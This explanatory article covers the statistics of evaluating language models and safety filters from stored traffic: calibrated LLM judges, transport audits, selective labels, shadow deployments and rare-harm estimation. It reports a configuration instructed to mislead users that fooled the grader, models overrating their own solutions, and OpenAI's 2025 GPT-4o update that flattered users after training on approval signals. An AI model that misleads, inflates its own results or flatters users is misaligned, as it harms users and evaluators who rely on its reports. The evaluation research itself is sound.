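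The calibrated grader ordered 94% of the pairs correctly on average across all sample sizes and label shares, and 99% with 5,000 replies and labels for 5% of them. The raw scores already ordered 91% correctly, so the correction improved the estimated levels and intervals much more than the ranking.

Labelling every reply from all five configurations with GPT-5 would have cost $55. The calibrated procedure cost $4.05, including $0.55 for 250 labels. The $0.55 covers labels only for the old model's replies, which the researchers used to calibrate the grader before reusing the calibration curve for the four candidates. The second term of the estimate therefore measures the curve's error on the old model, and the formula does not correct errors specific to a candidate. The 95% figure also excludes the configuration instructed to mislead users, for which the reused curve failed.

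### The transport audit

Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 of each candidate's replies for the transport test. They tested all four candidates, with a stricter threshold ($p<0.0125$) to allow for the four tests. The clone, the larger model and the parallel-universe configuration passed. The misleading configuration failed, with an average residual of −0.31, so the calibrated grader overrated its replies by nearly a third of the scale.

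Landesberg and Narayan give this configuration's value after correction as about 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for the others. The uncorrected estimate would then be 0.79, higher than every other model's, which does not fit a ranking accuracy of 94%. More likely, 0.48 is the estimate before correction and the true average is about 0.17. In that case, the ranking was right although the level was badly wrong, and the gap that reweighting missed was larger than 0.27.

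After a failed audit, the developer can add the average residual to the estimate, refit the curve on the candidate's own labels, or decline to report a level. Landesberg and Narayan decline by default, because adding a constant corrects only the overall average. They found a milder failure on programming problems, where running the code provides the target label. GPT-4o mini overrated its own solutions by 0.065 on average. Landesberg and Narayan advise against letting a model grade itself without an audit.

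A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 50 labels and the same strict threshold has an 80% chance of detecting an average residual of 0.09. With 200 labels, it has the same chance of detecting one of 0.05. A candidate could therefore pass while the grader overrates it by 0.03 or 0.04, which is more than many developers hope to gain from a new version. Reporting an interval for the average residual, rather than only the pass, shows how much the grader could be overrating the candidate.

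At the benchmark's prices, 200 audit labels for each of the four candidates would add $1.76, bringing the total to $5.81. This is only about 11% of the cost of labelling every reply.

A candidate can also pass because the grader's errors in different subgroups cancel, and they may stop cancelling after release. Suppose the grader underrates a candidate's short replies by 0.1 and overrates its long ones by 0.1, and half the test replies are long. If 70% of replies are long after release, the grader will overrate the candidate by 0.04, even though neither has changed.

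Landesberg and Narayan suggest sorting the labelled replies into ten equal groups by score and checking the average residual in each. This can reveal a grader that scores replies too high at the top of its range and too low at the bottom, which matters to a developer who plans to select the highest-scoring replies. With 200 labels, however, each group has only 20, so with the same standard deviation of 0.2 each group's average has a standard error of 0.045. Grouping by score can also miss errors that depend on something else, such as topic or language, so those need separate checks.

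### Correcting with the grader's error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the grader's error rates instead of its residuals. In the earlier classifier example, both models gave unsafe replies 2% of the time. Correcting the candidate's measured rate of 1.49% with the old model's catch rate gave 1.25%. The correction gave the correct 2% only when it used the candidate's own catch rate of 50%.

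Other corrections fail in the same example if the developer calibrates them on the old model. Among the old model's replies, 76.6% of the flagged ones and 0.41% of the unflagged ones were unsafe. Applying those shares to the candidate's flagged and unflagged replies gives an estimated unsafe rate of 1.54%.

| Quantity carried over from the old model | Estimate for the candidate | Apparent fall from 2.00% |
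|---|---|---|
| Catch rate and false-alarm rate | 1.25% | 38% |
| Average residual | 1.40% | 30% |
| Share of flagged and unflagged replies that are unsafe | 1.54% | 23% |
| None; the candidate's own value of any of these | 2.00% | 0% |

These methods make different assumptions about what stays the same across models. Calibrated scores assume that replies with the same score are equally likely to be good whichever model wrote them, so $\Pr(Y\mid S)$ is fixed. Rogan–Gladen assumes that the grader accepts the same share of good replies, and the same share of bad ones, from both models, so $\Pr(S\mid Y)$ is fixed.

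Bayes' rule links the two:

$$\Pr(Y\mid S)\propto\Pr(S\mid Y)\,\Pr(Y).$$

If the share of good replies changes while the error rates stay the same, the probability that a reply with a given score is good generally changes too, so a real improvement can break the first assumption. Suppose the candidate's true unsafe rate falls from 2% to 1%, while the classifier still catches 80% of unsafe replies and falsely flags 0.5% of safe ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct rate of 1%. Reusing the old probabilities that flagged and unflagged replies are unsafe gives 1.39%, which makes a 50% fall look like a 30% fall.

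### Which correction survived which shift

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated this kind of shift. The true accuracy was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the calibration data, and the judge's error rates were the same in both. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct replies and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, the formulas imply that the residual correction is off by 0.10 when the calibration accuracy is 25% or 75%.

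Landesberg and Narayan confirmed the result, which counts against their own method, on human preference votes from Chatbot Arena. They varied the share of wins in the calibration data and kept it at about 51% in the test data. With 30% wins in calibration, their method's estimate was too low by 0.14, and with 70% it was too high by 0.14. Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007.

The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when the grader's error rates depend on which model wrote the reply. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measures a judge's quality by Youden's $J$, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. $J$ is zero for a judge that guesses and one for a perfect judge. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen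 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, the two values were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. With a shared calibration, one biology comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence.

Correcting two models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them can make the comparison much worse. Suppose model A answers 65% of questions correctly and model B 70%. The judge classifies 65% of A's answers and 80% of B's correctly, and these rates are the same for right and wrong answers. It accepts 54.5% of A's answers and 62% of B's, so the raw gap is 7.5 points, while the true gap is 5. Applying A's error rates to both models gives estimated accuracies of 65% for A and 90% for B, a gap of 25 points.

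The 2026 study recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference in $J$ between models, each with an interval. Sharing a calibration requires that the interval for the difference include zero, but this does not prove that sharing is safe. Checking the interval requires labels from every model, so sharing saves less labeling. The developer can also use those labels to correct each model separately.

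When neither kind of shift is present, calibrated scores give more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen because they keep the difference between a 0.6 and a 0.9, which a yes-or-no verdict discards. Landesberg and Narayan compared the two methods on 9,999 preference pairs, using the same number of labels for each method. Both produced intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should, but the margin was ±0.015 for calibrated scores and ±0.136 for Rogan–Gladen.

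Rogan–Gladen is a weak baseline in that test. The judge's average $J$ was 0.41, which gives Rogan–Gladen about five times the variance of averaging the same labels when outcomes are evenly split. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that none of seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for Rogan–Gladen to have lower variance than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval. Under the paper's formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad replies needs an accuracy of at least 85%.

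### Why the labels must be held out

The staircase fit always reproduces the average of the labels it uses, so its average residual on those labels is exactly zero, even when the curve is badly wrong for new replies. If the developer used the same labels and the same curve for the correction, the correction would add nothing, and a transport audit on those labels would always pass. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns more generally that reusing training data makes the prediction errors look too small and makes the intervals too narrow.

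Landesberg and Narayan use cross-fitting to solve this problem without setting aside half of the scarce labels for calibration. They divide the labels into groups, fit the curve on all groups but one, compute residuals on the group left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports that a similar method gave narrower and more stable intervals than using half the labels to train the predictor.

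Labels also stop being held out when a developer uses them to choose the grader. If a developer tries ten wordings of the judge's instructions and keeps the one that agrees best with 200 expert verdicts, that agreement is partly luck, so the correction needs new verdicts. Cross-fitting the calibration curve does not fix this, because all 200 verdicts were already used to choose the instructions.

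A held-out test measures a reward model trained on only part of the data, and the best model at that sample size may not be the best after retraining on everything. In *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction*, Jain, Braun and Imaizumi (2026) try to avoid this problem by training on the full sample and then adjusting each prediction to remove the estimated influence of that record's own outcome. The adjusted predictions can be used both to select the reward model and to estimate the candidate's value.

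Jain and colleagues' proof requires conditions that stored conversations don't meet. The inputs must follow a normal distribution, and the old policy must choose from a fixed list of actions with known probabilities that don't depend on the input. The average reward for each action must depend on a single weighted sum of the input's features. The reward models are small neural networks of fixed depth and width, trained in a specified way. They also prove that without their adjustment, reusing the training data can give a wrong estimate after a single training step, even with unlimited data. Held-out labels remain the safer choice for a grader of free text.

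### A limit on label savings

Even an unbiased correction may save few labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the grader's verdicts and the target labels. With unlimited graded replies, $m$ labels are worth at most

$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a grader. Their main theorem shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this factor cannot exceed two. The theorem assumes yes-or-no labels and verdicts, a random sample of labels and an unbiased estimator. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give continuous scores.

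For example, suppose a candidate answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a judge that is also 90% accurate marks each answer correct if it matches the judge's own. In the best case, the judge is right whenever the candidate is wrong, so it errs only by rejecting correct answers. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and 1,000 labels combined with the judge's grades give as precise an estimate as 1,800 labels alone. If the judge's errors are split evenly between rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to only about 1,250.

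In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings above a factor of two, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit therefore matters most when a developer's new model may be better than any available judge. It does not apply to a strong judge evaluating a weak model, or to an estimate that reuses calibration from elsewhere at the risk of bias.

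The formula also gives reason to doubt the size of the advantage over Rogan–Gladen in the preference test. At a $J$ of 0.41, a margin nine times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's is about four times narrower than the labels alone would give. For the scores to narrow it that much, their correlation with the votes would have to be about 0.97, which is implausible for this judge. Something other than the scores probably narrowed the interval, or the methods did not use the same amount of information.

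Dorner and colleagues also explain why a judge with a high agreement rate still needs correction. If a judge agrees with the truth on 85% of a model's replies, its average verdict can be off by up to 15 points in either direction. If it is equally accurate on a second model, it can rank the two in the wrong order even when their true scores differ by up to 30 points.

A judge can reverse the order of models that are better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks an answer right if it matches its own, even when both are wrong. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 90, although B is better.

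### When a stronger model supplies the labels

All these methods correct the grader towards the average of the labels, however good or bad the labels are. In the main Arena experiment, GPT-5 supplied the labels, so the intervals contained GPT-5's average rating 95% of the time, and any bias it shared with the cheaper grader did not show up in the residuals. Landesberg and Narayan treat the choice of label as outside their method and assume that it matches what the people concerned value.

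The test set in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) illustrates the problem. Human experts scored 15 of its 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model. Its judges and the agents they evaluated also came from a single model family, so the study cannot show which errors are common to all language model judges.

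A strong model may still be a better labeller than a hurried crowdworker. Dorner and colleagues allow for this by treating crowdworkers' labels as another proxy when experts define the truth. The relevant quantity is the labeller's average error on the candidate's replies, measured against the outcome the developer cares about. A developer who has only a strong model's labels can truthfully report that the candidate improved according to that model.

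A few expert labels make it possible to correct the strong model's errors too. Let $f$ be the cheap grader's score, $G$ the strong model's label and $Y$ the expert's verdict. The estimate is the average of $f$ over all replies, plus the average of $G-f$ over those the strong model labelled, plus the average of $Y-G$ over those the experts labelled. If each group of replies is drawn at random from the candidate's, the errors of both models cancel on average.

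The experts' labels still determine most of the precision. Suppose 200 replies have expert labels $Y$, 1,000 have labels $G$ from the strong model and 10,000 have scores $f$. If the standard deviations are 0.20 for $Y-G$, 0.15 for $G-f$ and 0.20 for $f$, the margin of error is ±0.030. Averaging only the 200 expert labels, which have a standard deviation of 0.25, gives ±0.035.

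## Safety classifiers on stored traffic

The corrections so far assume that the developer can have an expert judge any of the candidate's replies. A safety filter can break this assumption, because a request that it blocks never gets a complete reply. How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. In prevalence estimation, the developer uses a classifier only to measure how common harmful content is in a store of conversations. The developer may instead want to know what would happen if a new classifier decided which requests to block. In that case, the old filter's past decisions limit which of the new classifier's mistakes anyone can see.

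### Counting toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, estimated what share of comments on news stories was toxic each week in 2022 on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. They defined a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make readers want to leave the discussion. They graded comments with the Perspective API, a public classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores each comment between 0 and 1.

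The data covered 15,564 stories on subjects such as politics and economics, each with at least ten comments on each of the three platforms. For each story, the researchers took the same number of comments from every platform. Otherwise, a platform whose users prefer controversial stories would have looked more toxic even if they discussed each story in the same tone as users elsewhere.

The target labels all came from August 2021. Wu and Resnick drew 1,144 comments from Reddit, 1,154 from Twitter/X and 1,162 from YouTube, sampling some score ranges more heavily than others. Five American crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test judged each comment, and the majority verdict became the label. Wu and Resnick fitted a calibration curve for each platform and applied it to every week of 2022 without collecting more labels. They estimated that 12.93% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39%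 on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities gave much higher figures on all three platforms.

### How the trend depended on the assumption

For the figures above, Wu and Resnick assumed that the calibration curves stayed the same. They made a second estimate for each week under the assumption behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, that the distribution of scores within each group, toxic and harmless comments, stays the same. For this estimate, they found the mix of the two groups that best reproduces the week's scores.

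The two estimates differed by far more than sampling error. In late 2022, Twitter/X was more toxic than Reddit under the first assumption and less toxic under the second. The paper's introduction calls the order of the platforms consistent, but that holds only if the calibration curves stayed the same. Without labels from 2022, the researchers could not check which assumption was right. Even 1,000 new random labels from each platform would not have settled the order, because the difference between Twitter/X and Reddit would have a standard error of about 1.25 percentage points, and the gap between the two annual figures is only 1.6.

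The methods disagree because the one based on a calibration curve damps changes and the other amplifies them. If the curve runs from 20% to 60%, the first method's estimates must stay within that range, whatever people post, while the other method's can jump to 0% or 100%. Wu and Resnick measured both effects on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They labelled up to 2,000 of 20,000 items in one data set and estimated the share of positive items in another.

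| What stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate from calibration curve | Estimate from score spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score spreads | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Score spreads | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held, even with the weak classifier. When the assumption was wrong, estimates were off by 3 to 7 points with the strong classifier and by 36 to 65 points with the weak one. A better classifier therefore mainly reduces the error caused by choosing the wrong assumption.

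In May 2022, in the middle of the study, Perspective began to give many comments much lower scores. This is the changed grader described at the start. Wu and Resnick noticed and fitted new calibration curves by rescoring the August 2021 comments. The raw scores and the alternative method both showed toxicity falling sharply at that point, while the estimates from the calibration curves barely moved. The researchers take this as a sign that a stable curve suits the task better, since people on three platforms probably did not become more polite just as the software changed. But the stable-curve method damps every change, so its estimates would tend to look steadier anyway.

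They also suggest repeating the analysis with a second, independent classifier and preferring the assumption under which the two agree. This check depends on the classifiers making different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data can share errors, so two classifiers could likewise agree on a wrong trend. Labelling a second sample from a later week is more direct, because it shows which property stayed the same.

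### Labels that depend on an earlier decision

A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant beforehand. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) formalised this difficulty for machine learning. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains a closely related problem in medicine. Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients they already suspect of having a disease, so the confirmed cases give a distorted picture of how well a cheaper test works.

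For each case $i$, the log contains a record $x_i$, the decision-maker $j_i$ and the decision $t_i$, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. It contains the outcome $y_i$ only if $t_i=1$. The decision-maker may have seen something missing from the record, such as a defendant's manner in court. The goal is to estimate a new rule's failure rate, the share of all cases that the rule would accept and that would then turn out badly. For a safety filter, acceptance means letting an exchange through, and a failure is a harmful reply that reaches the user.

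*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which such a log supports a single estimate. Among cases with the same record, the decision must not depend on the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of acceptance. If the decision-maker used unrecorded information, the log may support only a range of estimates. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such information leads to misleading evaluations.

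An automated filter comes close to meeting the first condition, because its decisions are based on text that the developer can store. If its threshold is fixed, it fails the second condition completely, because it blocks every exchange above the threshold. This is another case of deficient support, since the action "allow" is never logged for those exchanges. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same point about human experts, whose most obvious rejections never enter the labelled data.

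### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method handles unrecorded information by using differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a company assigns requests at random to human moderators. The most lenient moderator receives 1,000 requests, allows 900 and blocks 100. The company wants to know how well a new rule would perform if it allowed 800 of the 1,000.

The analyst starts with the 900 allowed requests, whose outcomes are known. The analyst ranks them by the new rule's risk score and removes the riskiest 100. If 12 of the remaining 800 led to harm, the estimated failure rate is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. The analyst can compare this with the failure rate of a stricter moderator who also allowed 80% of requests, because requests were assigned to moderators at random.

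In symbols, let $D_q$ be all the cases of the most lenient decision-maker $q$, and let $R_q(r)$ be the accepted cases that remain once the analyst has removed enough of them to reach the acceptance rate $r$. The estimate is

$$\hat u(r)=\frac{1}{|D_q|}\sum_{i\in R_q(r)}\mathbf 1\{\text{case } i \text{ turned out badly}\}.$$

Contraction requires yes-or-no outcomes, random assignment and decision-makers who differ in leniency. It can't evaluate a rule more lenient than the most lenient decision-maker, who must have handled enough cases to give a precise estimate. The new rule should also reject the cases that this person rejected. If the new rule would allow 40 of the lenient moderator's 100 blocked requests, it would have to block 40 more of the others to keep its total at 800. The 40 newly blocked requests could include all, some or none of the 12 known failures, and the outcomes of the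 40 newly allowed requests are unknown, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5.2%.

A single filter with one threshold offers no differences in leniency to exploit. A developer could create them by applying a more lenient threshold to a small random share of traffic, but that would mean deliberately letting some harmful replies through.

Unlike courts, developers can also have the model complete its reply to a blocked request in a closed environment, then show that reply to an expert instead of the user. The expert's verdict supplies the missing label if the developer uses the same model, settings and tools as in deployment. The developer still does not know what the user would have done with the reply.

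### Agreeing with the old filter

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core problem as evaluating a system on data collected under the earlier system it is meant to improve on. Such an evaluation can favour a filter that copies its predecessor.

The old filter handles 100,000 requests, of which 2,000 would lead to harmful replies. It blocks 1,600 of these and 490 harmless requests. Experts label everything it allowed. Filter A blocks everything the old filter blocked, plus 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests the old filter allowed. Filter B blocks 1,550 of the 1,600 harmful requests the old filter caught, but only 90 of the 490 harmless ones. It also blocks 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests the old filter allowed.

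| Treatment of the old filter's blocks | Harmful requests caught by A | Harmless requests blocked by A | Harmful requests caught by B | Harmless requests blocked by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% | 590 | 87.5% | 290 |
| All counted as harmful | 88% | 100 | 74% | 200 |
| Left out | 25% | 100 | 50% | 200 |

Filter B catches more harm than filter A and raises fewer false alarms. If the developer treats every old block as correct, A appears better on both measures, because each harmless request that the old filter blocked and B rightly lets through counts as a miss. Leaving out the old blocks correctly shows that B catches more harm, but A still appears to raise fewer false alarms. A actually raises twice as many as B, but 490 of its 590 are on requests that the old filter also blocked by mistake, so they are left out of the count.

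Having experts review a small random sample of blocked requests corrects this. In a sample of 300, they would find about 70 harmless requests. Filter A would block all 70, and filter B would block about 13. Multiplying by 2,090/300 gives about 490 false alarms for A and 90 for B among all the blocked requests, close to the true numbers.

Reviewing allowed traffic finds the harm that the old filter missed, but it takes many more labels. Only 400 of the 97,910 allowed requests in the example are harmful, so a random sample of 300 would contain one or two of them.

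### Silent trials on live traffic

In a shadow deployment, a developer runs a new filter on live traffic before launch and records its decisions without acting on them. Exchanges that the new filter would have blocked run to completion, so experts can label them. However, any exchanges that an older filter blocks during the trial remain incomplete.

Anthropic ran such a trial for a filter aimed at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A first stage that uses little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system.

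The earlier figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which found that the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.17 points. Cunningham and colleagues also list rates on production traffic for three other systems.

| System | Share of production queries refused |
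|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads the reply together with the request | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version of that classifier | 0.036% |
| Final system | 0.050% |

The final system refused about a third fewer queries than the previous generation in this table, a much smaller reduction than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. Two of the other new designs refused even fewer.

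These figures are the shares of all queries flagged, correctly or not, so they limit the number of false alarms but don't give the share of harmless queries flagged. The final system would flag about 500 of every million queries, so even if every flag were wrong, false alarms would make up no more than 0.05% of traffic. Experts could label all 500 to count the false alarms exactly.

The flag rate is a poor measure of missed harm. A developer can give almost any filter a rate of 0.05% by adjusting its threshold, and a low rate can guarantee misses. If 1,000 of a million queries were harmful, a filter that flagged 500 could catch at most half of them. Cunningham and colleagues tested robustness separately, by paying people to attack the system. Those attacks show how hard the filter is to defeat, but not how much harm it misses in ordinary traffic.

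### How many labels a rare harm needs

The earlier example of a false fall in unsafe replies shows how many labels it takes to find missed harm. There, the candidate's average residual was 0.51 percentage points. Of every 100,000 replies, 1,000 were unsafe replies that the classifier missed, with a residual of +1. Another 490 were false alarms, with a residual of −1, and the rest had a residual of zero. The standard deviation is therefore

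$$\sqrt{0.0149-0.0051^2}\approx0.122.$$

With 400 random labels, the standard error is 0.122/√400, or 0.61 points, which is larger than the bias itself. For the expected residual to be three standard errors from zero, the developer needs about

$$\left(\frac{3\times0.122}{0.0051}\right)^2\approx5{,}100$$

labels. To show with the same confidence that the residual differs between the old model and the candidate, the developer needs about 5,900 labels from each.

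Random labels are inefficient because most go to replies that nearly everyone would call safe. Stratified sampling divides the replies into bands by the classifier's score and labels a larger share of some bands than of others. To undo the imbalance, each label counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i\in L}\frac{Y_i}{q_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of replies, $L$ is the labelled set, $Y_i$ is 1 for an unsafe reply and $q_i$ is the probability with which the developer selected reply $i$ for labelling. This is the principle behind importance weighting, but here the developer sets the probabilities and so knows them exactly. The most efficient division, which statisticians call Neyman allocation, gives each band labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the labels within it. Wu and Resnick loosely followed this rule when they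 chose comments for their crowdworkers.

Suppose most of the 1,000 missed replies in the example scored just below the classifier's threshold. Neyman allocation then gives roughly this plan.

| Score band | Replies | Unsafe replies | Labels | Replies each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,490 | 1,000 | 140 | 11 |
| Borderline | 5,510 | 900 | 410 | 13 |
| Low | 93,000 | 100 | 610 | 152 |

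With these 1,160 labels, the developer can estimate the unsafe rate with a standard error of 0.17 percentage points, the same precision as 5,100 random labels would give. A two-stage filter like Anthropic's already sorts traffic into such bands, since some exchanges reach the second classifier without being flagged. If replies were sorted only into flagged and unflagged, the developer would still need about 3,900 labels for the same precision, because the missed replies would be scattered among 98,510 others.

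### Why low-scoring replies need labels too

More than half the labels in this plan go to the low-scoring band, where harm is rarest, because the classifier did not recognise the candidate's new wording and could give low scores to unsafe replies that use it. Suppose the 800 missed replies with the new wording all score low, and the other 200 missed replies fall in the borderline band. A developer who labels only flagged and borderline replies to save effort will then find an unsafe rate of 1.2% instead of 2.0%, and report a 40% fall that did not happen.

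The estimate is still correct on average because all three bands have labels, even though the developer planned for a different pattern. But its standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.36 points. Each unsafe reply in the low band now represents 152 others, so finding one more or one fewer moves the estimate by 0.15 points.

The estimate for the low band can also mislead when the labelled sample contains no unsafe replies. If the band contains 100 unsafe replies, as in the table, a random sample of 610 has about a 52% chance of including none. The usual formula then gives the band a standard error of zero, which overstates the certainty of the estimate. It is safer to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 610 replies in the band are unsafe. Undetected harm could still account for up to 0.46 percentage points of the unsafe rate across all traffic, almost as much as the bias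 the developer set out to find.

### Estimating one-in-a-million harms

For much rarer harms, even a well-designed sample of stored replies will usually contain none. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that $n$ random samples give almost no information about probabilities well below $1/n$. They tested alternatives to random sampling on models with one to four layers, small enough that they could establish the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs.

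One study compared methods for estimating how often a given token would be a language model's top choice. It used tokens whose true frequency was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. One method searched for inputs that produced the token and reweighted the results. Another extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both beat random sampling, and the search was usually better. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that for the rarest tokens the search often finds no input that produces the token and returns an estimate of zero.

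Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used reweighting to estimate how often full-size models would answer a given request harmfully if asked it repeatedly. To see more failures, they sampled from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then corrected for the change with importance weights. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

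Reweighting failed in the Arena experiment, but the conditions here are more favourable because the researchers had the models' weights and could choose a sampling model that was close to the original and often produced the replies of interest. A log, by contrast, comes from whichever model was in service and contains few examples of a rare harm.

The estimates still depend on the judge that labels replies as harmful. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 random replies to each request, their judge found at least one harmful reply for 74.0% of the requests. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one reply in a set of 10,000 safe ones. Measuring such small probabilities therefore requires a judge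 whose false-alarm rate is far below them, or experts who check the flagged replies. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may be a source of error.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem in part of its evaluation by asking models to write code and running tests on the result. It concentrates 1,024 labelled samples where failures are more common, then uses them to estimate the failure rate of the model in question. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most targets. The paper also found that the earlier method of Angell and colleagues underestimated failure rates on average.

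None of this replaces a sample of real requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test, and the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, rewording raised the probability from about one in a million to 19%. A few phrasings can therefore account for most of the risk, and a test that omits them will underestimate the average risk.

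The researchers also used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question almost certainly appeared in both groups, which makes this test easier than predicting the risk from next month's users. Angell and colleagues suggest extending the method to ordinary requests, which stored traffic could supply.

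### How users respond to a new filter

Stored traffic shows what people wrote while the old filter was in place. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies settings where the population changes in response to each new classifier and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for accepted cases. Safety filtering fits this description. People whose harmless requests are blocked may rephrase them or leave, and people who want harmful answers may look for wording that gets through.

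For example, suppose 1,000 people each make one harmful request and a new filter blocks 800. On stored traffic, the filter would appear to stop 80% of these people. If 400 of the blocked users rephrase and the filter catches only half of the new attempts, another 200 get an answer, so the filter has stopped only 60% of the original 1,000.

A silent trial can't show how users respond to the new filter's blocks, because they never encounter its decisions. To measure this, the developer has to turn the new filter on for a random share of users, keep the old one for everyone else, and track what both groups do after a block.

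## Two ChatGPT updates judged from user data in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI ran this kind of trial on a new model instead of a filter. It gave a small number of ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, the default model at the time, and tracked how they reacted. They seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April. On 28 April the company began withdrawing it because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

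### The April update to GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

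The combined model did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test general behaviour and skills such as mathematics and coding. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some in-house experts who tried the model said it "felt" slightly off, though they didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the trial instead of their impressions.

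*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company had made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the trial, users preferred replies from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH too readily prolonged conversations and praised the user.

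On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had caused the problem, so the late-March version was sycophantic too. A trial that compares a candidate with the old model measures only the difference between them, so it can't reveal a fault they share.

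### User approval as a target label

A live trial removes the off-policy problem because users react to the candidate model's own replies. The developer needs no importance weights and no grader to predict their reactions. If the target label is whether users approve of a reply, the trial measures the real gain directly.

But OpenAI wanted a model that was good for its users, and approval was a stand-in for that. For example, suppose 2,000 of every 100,000 conversations are about a risky decision, such as quitting a job on impulse. With the old model, users approve of 70% of replies in both risky and ordinary conversations, and 5% of replies in the risky ones are harmful. The candidate is more flattering, so approval rises to 73% in ordinary conversations and 80% in risky ones. But 15% of its replies in the risky conversations are harmful. Harmful replies therefore rise from 100 to 300, while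 overall approval rises from 70% to 73.1%, partly because of the higher approval in risky conversations.

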